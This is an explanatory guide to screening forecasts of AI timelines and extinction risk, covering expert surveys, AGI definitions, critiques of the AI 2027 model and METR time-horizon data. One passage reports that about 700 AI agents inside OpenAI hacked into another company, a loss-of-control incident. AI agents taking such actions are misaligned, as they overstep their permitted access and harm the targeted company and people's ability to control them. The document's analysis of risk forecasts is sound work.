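# Screening expert forecasts of AI capabilities and risks for unsupported reasoning and weak analogies

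## What a forecast about AI asserts and how to restate it

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters regularly publish predictions about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human workers, what tasks it will manage next year and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Ministries, investors and courts have to decide which of these predictions to rely on. They can seldom wait for the outcome, and the largest claims have no close precedent, but they can screen the forecasts. Screening means examining the data, method and reasoning behind a forecast in order to exclude, discount or accept it.

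Most forecasts about AI concern dates, capabilities or harms. One date forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. In spring 2026, its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ enough to move the date by decades.

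The same panel made a capability forecast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At the stricter rate of 80%, the best system managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. (METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.)

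The best-known recent forecast of harm came from Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Forecasts about AI come in a few standard forms. One forecaster's median year is the year by which she gives the event even odds, while a panel's is usually the middle answer when its members' years are sorted. Hubinger instead chose a date and gave a probability for it. A range gives more information, as when the LEAP experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

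Readers can convert one form of forecast into another if they keep its conditions. The panel's years apply only if most panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and the year by which they give AGI even odds falls between 2050 and 2065. Multiplying two medians gives only an approximation, but accounting for the condition can only push the date later.

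The support for a forecast is separate from its form. Some forecasters choose a set of past cases, called a comparison class or reference class, and use its base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Others build a model, a set of explicit assumptions from which they calculate a date or a probability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model that used METR's time horizons to estimate when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises that model.

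Many forecasters have neither a count nor a model, so they rely on their own judgment. The number they give is a subjective probability, which states a degree of belief. For example, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, about the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he said, and then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts, makes collecting such numbers more orderly but does not turn them into frequencies. Whether to trust them depends largely on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and measuring that takes many settled forecasts.

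Reviewers screen forecasts mainly for two faults. One is an analytical gap, a step from data to conclusion that neither the data nor a stated method supports. The term comes from US evidence law, where judges apply it to expert testimony. For example, an analyst might cite METR's measurements of rising time horizons on software tasks and conclude that AI will run hospitals by 2029. Even if the data are excellent, the analyst has given no reason to think that progress on software tasks will lead to AI running hospitals.

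A forecast that reasons from a single precedent may rest on a weak analogy. An argument from analogy infers that because AI resembles something in some ways, it will also resemble it in another. The argument is weak when the known similarities have little to do with the inferred one. For example, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first use of electricity by two to four decades. A forecaster might infer that gains from AI will take as long. But software can reach its users through the cloud almost at once, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. If the gains from electricity were delayed because factories had to be rebuilt, the gains from AI may not take as long.

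The screener then excludes the forecast by giving it no weight, discounts it by giving it less weight than its author's confidence invites, or accepts it as it stands. The verdict depends on how well the forecast is supported, and an unsupported forecast may still be true. Nobody can rule out that Hinton's 10% is exactly right, for example. Exclusion means only that the forecast gives nobody a reason to change their mind. The screener treats comforting forecasts the same way. If a professor puts the risk at zero because earlier scares came to nothing, that choice of comparison class needs as much inspection as Hinton's number.

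### Rewriting the forecast

The screener first rewrites the forecast so that anyone can tell what would make it come true. A complete restatement includes the event, the date, the probability, whose estimate it is, the conditions under which the forecast holds and the observation that would settle it. Where the forecaster left something out, the screener writes "not stated" and lists the possible readings of the wording. A screener who guesses instead would be evaluating their own forecast rather than the expert's.

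Public warnings often leave most of the entries blank. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who warns of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and calls the risk of it "meaningful". The restatement below is based on that sentence alone.

| Entry | Christiano's words | Restatement |
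|---|---|---|
| Event | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | People lose control of AI systems, cannot regain it, and suffer catastrophic damage; scale of damage not stated |
| Date | "in the very near term" | Not stated; could mean one year or five |
| Probability | "meaningful risk" | Not stated; could mean 1% or 30% |
| Conditions | none | Not stated; presumably that companies continue on their present course |
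| Settling observation | none | Not stated; for example, developers and governments admit that they have tried to shut a system down and failed, after damage on an agreed scale |
| Whose estimate | speaks for himself | Christiano's own judgment |

The forecast describes the event more precisely than its date or probability. In the summer of 2026, the Los Angeles Times recounts, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company. People recovered from that loss of control, so it would not count as the forecast event. The date and probability are so loose that Christiano's words fit both "at least a 1% chance by the end of 2031" and "at least a 25% chance by the end of 2027", though the 25% version needs far stronger evidence. A fair screener tests the weakest reading first, because the speaker is surely committed to it and refuting the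 strongest reading would not refute it. Likewise, supporters cannot cite the sentence as testimony for 25%.

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to settle by observation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that one can prove or disprove them. Restating Hubinger's forecast with a date partly meets this objection, because anyone alive in September 2036 can say that the event did not occur. They still can't say whether 10% was the right number, since a 10% forecast allows for either outcome. Testing the number would require a long run of forecasts with known outcomes, and extinction can't be observed repeatedly.

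Dates and conditions also tend to change or disappear when a forecast is repeated, so a reader screening Hubinger's forecast has to check Hubinger's own words. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. The summary printed above the Los Angeles Times article instead says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner, and credits the estimate to Anthropic's "researchers" rather than to one researcher. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards, but the summary omits both qualifications.

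Other insiders gave higher numbers that month, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) shows how differently they framed their forecasts. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability of human extinction at about 50% and named no date in the interview. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The average of 10%, 50% and 70% is 43%, but that is not the probability of any outcome the three people forecast.

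The conditions attached to a forecast can change its probability as much as evidence can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI progress might soon compress six years of advances into two. Superforecasters, people selected for high measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave this an 8% probability. Their estimate rose to 18% assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The two figures will seem to contradict each other if they are quoted without their conditions.

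A person or model that gives a number may be repeating someone else's estimate. When researchers asked 241 language models about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median estimate was 10.0%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) attributes this partly to the expert polls in the models' training data.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The most serious mistakes concern the event being forecast, and the largest surveys of AI researchers show how serious they are. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run these surveys four times. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task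 better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

Each respondent gave three pairs, each with a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

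| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows are historical. The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives 122 years from the survey. The last row is the newest, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, which left 1,580 after the removal of people invited by mistake. The survey team suspects that it heard too little from the leading AI companies, whose staff now publish less at the venues it drew its list from.

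Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations in the right-hand column should be no later than the date for tasks in the left-hand column. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why it is later, but they suggest some possible reasons. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the question about occupations did not. Only the question about occupations came after a warm-up, in which respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and then named an occupation likely to be automated last. Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

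The statement "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" gives only one of the 2023 survey's two forecasts. An accurate restatement includes both: even odds by 2047 for every task, if nothing major disrupts science, and even odds by 2116 for every occupation, with no such condition. Journalists and analysts have mostly repeated the earlier date. A reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the task figures have circulated far more widely than the occupation figures, and it pools the two into a single estimate. Pooling prevents selective quotation but doesn't show which question the researchers understood.

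The wording of the question changed the answers even when the event stayed the same. Half the respondents were asked for the year when an event would reach a fixed probability ("when will the chance reach 50%?"), and the other half for its probability by a fixed year ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). For high-level machine intelligence, respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues know of no reason to trust one format over the other, so they weighted them equally. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the two formats' results, roughly 2040 and 2057.

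The survey asked one group for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another group was asked for the probability of the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10% and its mean 19.4%. This narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so at least one of the groups was not reporting a worked-out probability. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the broad question was 10% in the 2024 round. Newspapers that call this "a 10% chance of extinction" leave out the disempowerment that the question included.

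Grace and colleagues concede that the large effects of small wording changes suggest even the aggregate survey answers are not an accurate guide. That is a reason for a screener to discount the dates heavily, but not to exclude them. The forecast dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 under both definitions, and a shift that appears under both is better evidence of changing opinion than any single year in the table.

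### Definitions of AGI

The surveys at least printed their definitions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used its own definition of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year was 2040. A reader who compares this with 2061, the year from the survey conducted in 2016, will think that experts had grown more cautious, when the definition had become stricter, from most professions to every task.

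Even specialists sometimes misstate what a forecast asserts. Sarma and colleagues describe the Grace definition correctly in their summary, but in their chapter on methods they attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to Grace's figures. They also write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although respondents were told in the question to disregard it.

Their own scheme for sorting definitions is still useful. It distinguishes when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and from when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" may both turn out to be right.

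Current forecasts vary just as widely. The investor Nathan Benaich closed the *State of AI Report* of October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether this prediction can be scored, Lee (2026) observes that it comes without a definition. The omission matters because the report grades its own predictions every year and requires every condition in a prediction to be met. Lee compares the prediction with an April 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who gave 2028 as the date for AI that can take over the coding at an AI company.

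The LEAP panel's 2050 forecast is about a much harder test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

Someone could believe all three dates at once if they read Benaich's forecast as a modest enough claim. Restating forecasts removes apparent disagreements like this one, but some disagreements about timelines are real. Sarma and colleagues find that even when the definition is held constant, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

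Even when a report defines its terms, a published forecast may come from a different question than readers assume. When LEAP began in 2025, *Introducing LEAP* announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that panelists had instead been asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A panelist who felt sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 20%, and readers would have thought she saw a 20% chance of rapid progress. The institute has since corrected its wording.

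## Tracing the steps from data to conclusion

After restating the forecast, the screener works out how its author reached it. She lists every claim the conclusion needs, including those the author left unstated, and labels each one measured, derived, cited or judged. A measured claim reports an observation, such as a test score, and a derived claim is calculated from others on the list. A cited claim comes from someone else's work, where it may itself be a guess. A judged claim is the forecaster's own estimate.

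Then she asks what justifies each step. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms, an argument starts from data, its warrant is the rule that permits the step from the data to the conclusion, and its backing is the support for that rule. Forecasters usually present the data and leave readers to supply the warrant. Suppose an analyst notes that the tasks AI can handle have grown steadily longer since 2019 and concludes that they will keep growing at the same rate until 2035. The warrant is that whatever drove the growth will continue, and its backing would have to include evidence about future spending on chips and researchers. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that AI companies can't keep raising investment and headcount at the present pace into the 2030s. An analyst who has no answer to this objection has left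 an analytical gap.

Some errors show up only when the steps are combined, so the screener also tests the forecast as a whole. She varies the inputs, tries other curves that fit the same data, checks the results against what has already happened, and compares any code with the write-up. Critics ran all of these tests on the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, and each test revealed a problem.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

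In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills almost everyone by 2030. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks, but probably few of them read the supplement. In it, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who had also worked on METR's time-horizon measurements, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

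The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements into the future. With Lifland's inputs, its claims look like this:

| Claim | Label | Support |
|---|---|---|
| In early 2025, AI could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success | Measured | METR's tests |
| That horizon was doubling every 4.5 months | Judged | Lies between METR's rates for 2019–2025 (7 months) and 2024–2025 (3.5 months) |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Judged, with 45% weight | Arguments about the nature of long tasks |
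| AI makes research 1.1 times as fast now, and a superhuman coder will make it 8.5 times as fast | Judged | The forecasters' estimates |
| A superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of 10 work-years | Judged | An allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real engineering |
| The median arrival date is August 2027 | Derived | Computer simulation |

Only the first row is a plain measurement. Forecasts have to rely on judgment because nobody can measure the future, but the date depends on the judged rows, so the screener should spend her time on those. The forecasters did not treat the output as their final view. When they published, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was 2028. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year.

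The third row turned out to matter most. Lifland and Jurkovic gave 45% weight to steady doubling, 45% to doublings that speed up and 10% to doublings that slow down. In the version that speeds up, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If T is the length of the first doubling and a is the fraction by which each one shortens, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

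months in all. As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed T/a. With T at 4.5 and a at 0.1, the limit is 45 months. On this curve AI reaches any horizon whatever, a billion years included, in under four years. For later dates the formula stops giving sensible answers, and when the critic titotal entered the year 2030, it returned a complex number.

### Varying the inputs

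A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published the longest critique of the model, in June 2025. One objection was that the starting data hardly affect the result, which anyone can check with the formula. A work-year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to 10 work-years multiplies the horizon by 80,000. That is about 16.3 doublings, which take about 37 months. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need almost 36 more doublings, but they would add only eight months.

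The table varies one input at a time. It leaves out the speed-up from AI doing research, which would shorten every entry.

| Change | Months to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| None (15 minutes to 10 work-years, T = 4.5, a = 0.1) | 37 |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds | 45 |
| Lower the threshold to 1.5 work-months, Jurkovic's choice | 29 |
| T = 2.5 months | 21 |
| T = 9 months | 74 |
| a = 0.2 | 22 |
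| a = 0, meaning steady doubling | 73 |

The forecasters gave 2.5 to 9 months as their 80% range for T, and varying T across that range moves the date by more than four years. They gave no range for a, although setting it to zero adds three years. They also gave no range for the starting horizon, but this omission made little difference. With steady doubling, however, the nanosecond start would delay the date by more than 13 years. Another reader ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

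### The case for a faster-than-exponential curve

Lifland's main argument for choosing a curve that speeds up starts from an AI that beats the best humans at every task. Such an AI would succeed however long a task took a person, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the doublings must speed up at some point before it does. He also argues that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes a lot of separate knowledge, while going from a 100-year project to a 500-year one takes little more than slightly better planning and error correction.

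titotal thought the reverse more likely for language models. An amateur with tutorials can do a week's programming job, but a year's job needs experience, and there are far fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, raised a problem with the definition. METR times only the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a task, and does it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task, and an AI that fails it most of the time looks worse than people when it is much better.

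Even if Lifland is right on both points, he has shown only that doublings get faster eventually. The model assumed that they already do, by 10% each time from 15 minutes onwards. Lifland later estimated how hard various doublings would be, before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. He expected a substantial effect only once tasks took weeks or months, and he conceded that by this standard the curve was too aggressive for shorter tasks.

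Past data can't show which forecast is right, because different curves fit them equally well. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, both with three adjustable numbers and both growing faster than an exponential. They fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story for ignoring some of the data, and got dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from within a year to never. A later reanalysis with more models, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four curve shapes that fit equally well. With steady doubling, the horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while with a curve that bends upwards it would do so between mid-2028 and early 2032.

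### Checking the past and the code

A model of how AI speeds up research should give plausible results for past years. titotal ran one such model backwards and found that it put AI's effect on the speed of research in 2022 at a multiplier of about 0.6. Taken literally, this means AI slowed research down, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%.

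The cause was a coding error. The program raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 by equal ratios, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point and falls below 1 if continued into the past. Lifland had meant to apply equal ratios only to the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The multiplier would then be 1.87 at the halfway point and never fall below 1. The published code therefore modeled AI as speeding up its own development far too early.

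The comparison of code and write-up concerned mainly the second method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred. It began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks built by METR. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to find when AI would match the best human, after assuming that scores would level off a third above that mark. The fitted curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation never used it. Each forecaster typed in a range instead: Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. A reader who saw the graph would think that a cited or measured claim stood where the code had a judged one. (titotal first wrote that the write-up omitted this input altogether, and withdrew the charge when shown the table that contained it.)

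The best-known chart had a similar fault. It showed past AI systems beside a rising curve, and two of the authors shared later versions with new results as evidence for the forecast. titotal found that no run of the model had produced the curve. The chart's caption also gave a different rate from the model's, with each doubling 15% easier than the last instead of 10%.

### The forecasters' reply

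Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues accepted much of this. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. They acknowledged the coding error, which alone had made the median nine months too early. They agreed that they should have plotted a real run of the model or said clearly that they had not, and they later found another bug in the chart's curve. They pointed out that a typical run predicted slower progress in 2025 than the chart did, so plotting one would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for the model. They agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and that they had explained their equations poorly. They also withdrew one argument for the upward-bending curve, about the shrinking delay between building and releasing a model, after titotal showed that it counted against such a curve.

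The forecasters applied every correction from both critics and a few of their own. The median from the time-horizon method then moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters rejected the charge that they had favoured the upward-bending curve too much, and said they should have given it more weight. They answered the 15-nanosecond objection by arguing that the pace of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. On the same curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double it and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes, so the absurd result no longer follows. However, the date still depends on T and a, both of which the forecasters had chosen by judgment.

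They reported that fixing the coding error makes the upward-bending curve fit past data much better and the steady curve fit worse. They called the good fit largely luck, since they had not run this check before publishing.

The deepest disagreement was over what such a model is for. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a model that has neither strong theory behind it nor a good fit to data. The forecasters replied that everyone acts on some view of AI timelines, whether they state it or not. A student who ignores the subject and enrols in law school, for example, is betting that AI will not transform the profession soon. The forecasters prefer intuition informed by a flawed model to intuition alone. They compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which help planners even though nobody expects a war to follow the script. They also argued that models improve only if people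 publish them and let others find the mistakes.

Publishing the code let outsiders find the error, which is a good reason to publish. An expert who gives only a number might be making worse mistakes that nobody can check. But this supports consulting models in general, not the August 2027 date. A date that moves 27 months when other people read the code deserves much less weight. The more modest claim that 2027 was a serious possibility held up better, at a probability of 30%.

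The team's later model drops RE-Bench and represents the automation of research in more detail, with diminishing returns to effort. It also measures progress against effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so a slowdown in investment slows the forecast progress. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives a 90% probability to curves that bend upwards, with a wide spread over how sharply they bend. He based that spread partly on his blind estimates and partly on the fit to past data. He named two main weaknesses, which are that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. The 2025 version also relied on judgment for both.

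### What METR's measurements support

The model's one plain measurement, the 50% time horizon, has become the most closely watched number in AI forecasting. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI takes, since the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

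To find a system's horizon, METR first establishes how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, usually about four of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until mid-2026, too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable, so it relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve on which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

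log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly p falls as t increases. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p equals 0.8.

Since METR reads both horizons off one curve, the gap between them depends on β and can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Forecasters who compare one system's 50% figure with another's 80% figure can therefore report a tenfold advance that didn't happen or miss one that did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are also off by an order of magnitude. Success rates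 vary among tasks of the same length, so neither figure gives the AI's chance on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Models' time horizons have been growing faster. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on new and harder tasks, with 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March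 2025.

The forecasters were right about speed. By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A horizon that started at 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubled every 4.5 months would have reached 1 hour 51 minutes by then, or 2 hours 21 minutes if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The measured horizon exceeds both projections, neither of which accounts for AI speeding up research.

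The same comparison can't show which curve is right, because both predictions lie well within a factor of two of the measurement, and METR (2026) puts its historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. The measurements have also lagged behind the scenario's own chart. Naam recalls in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart had AI completing tasks that take people months, at 80% success, by late 2026. METR's longest horizon for a public model is about three and a half working days, at the easier standard of 50% success.

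The trend in time horizons can be more reliable than any single horizon. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. A systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is double its true value, every horizon is doubled too, and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, the true doubling time could differ if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

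Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they found a subtler problem, which is that some doublings of the time horizon take a larger gain in ability than others. They let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, whereas METR had assumed a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the relation is nearly flat, so an AI that can do a 3-minute task is not far from doing a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes much more ability. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, and some of the apparent progress in that period took little added ability. A forecaster would not have been justified in applying the doubling time from those years to longer tasks. Doublings then came even faster on the harder tasks, so the flat stretch can't explain the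 later growth.

Other evidence suggests that the growth extends beyond METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of roughly five months on a different benchmark, though it used a language model's estimates of human times. It is less clear whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. At the time of that prediction, growth was about tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

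### From test tasks to real work

Even if the trend continues exactly, a forecaster who uses it to predict automated research or lost jobs must also justify assuming that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR warns against assuming this. The people it times have little or no background in each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, so an employee who knows the project would often finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI did worse on messier tasks, and its success rate dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of by automated tests alone.

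Horizons also vary widely by field. METR found them similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Epoch AI, a research group, made the same point. At the time, AI failed most of a set of computer tasks that took people about two minutes, but it could search texts that would take most people days to read.

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An earlier METR study compared how much AI and people achieve per dollar on a real project, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading models of mid-2026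 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, with budgets of up to $10,000 a run, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% speed-up.

The most direct evidence on real work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of the company's research tasks that AI agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve the models.

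Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. He estimates that AI handles research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He finds that the horizons others infer from AI companies' general capability scores are 41 and 33 times too long. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

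His choice of the 80% standard matters a great deal. If one treats the two groups of OpenAI tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's kind of curve through them, the horizons come out roughly as follows:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

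A curve through two points reproduces any error in them, and the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data. The last 80% figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since he adjusted his upwards for vague or impossible tasks. Still, the calculation shows how both sides can cite the same company. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. The 50% figure is relevant to a forecast about researchers who check an agent's work and discard the failures. For a forecast about agents working unsupervised, even 80% may be too low a standard.

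The levels differ more than the growth rates. OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, while METR's figure for November is 27 hours, about twelve times as long. Differences between the models tested may explain some of the gap, and so may the background knowledge of OpenAI's staff. Naam notes that an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Lifland had allowed for such a gap when he set his threshold at 10 work-years, but a forecaster who applies METR's figures directly to real jobs has not.

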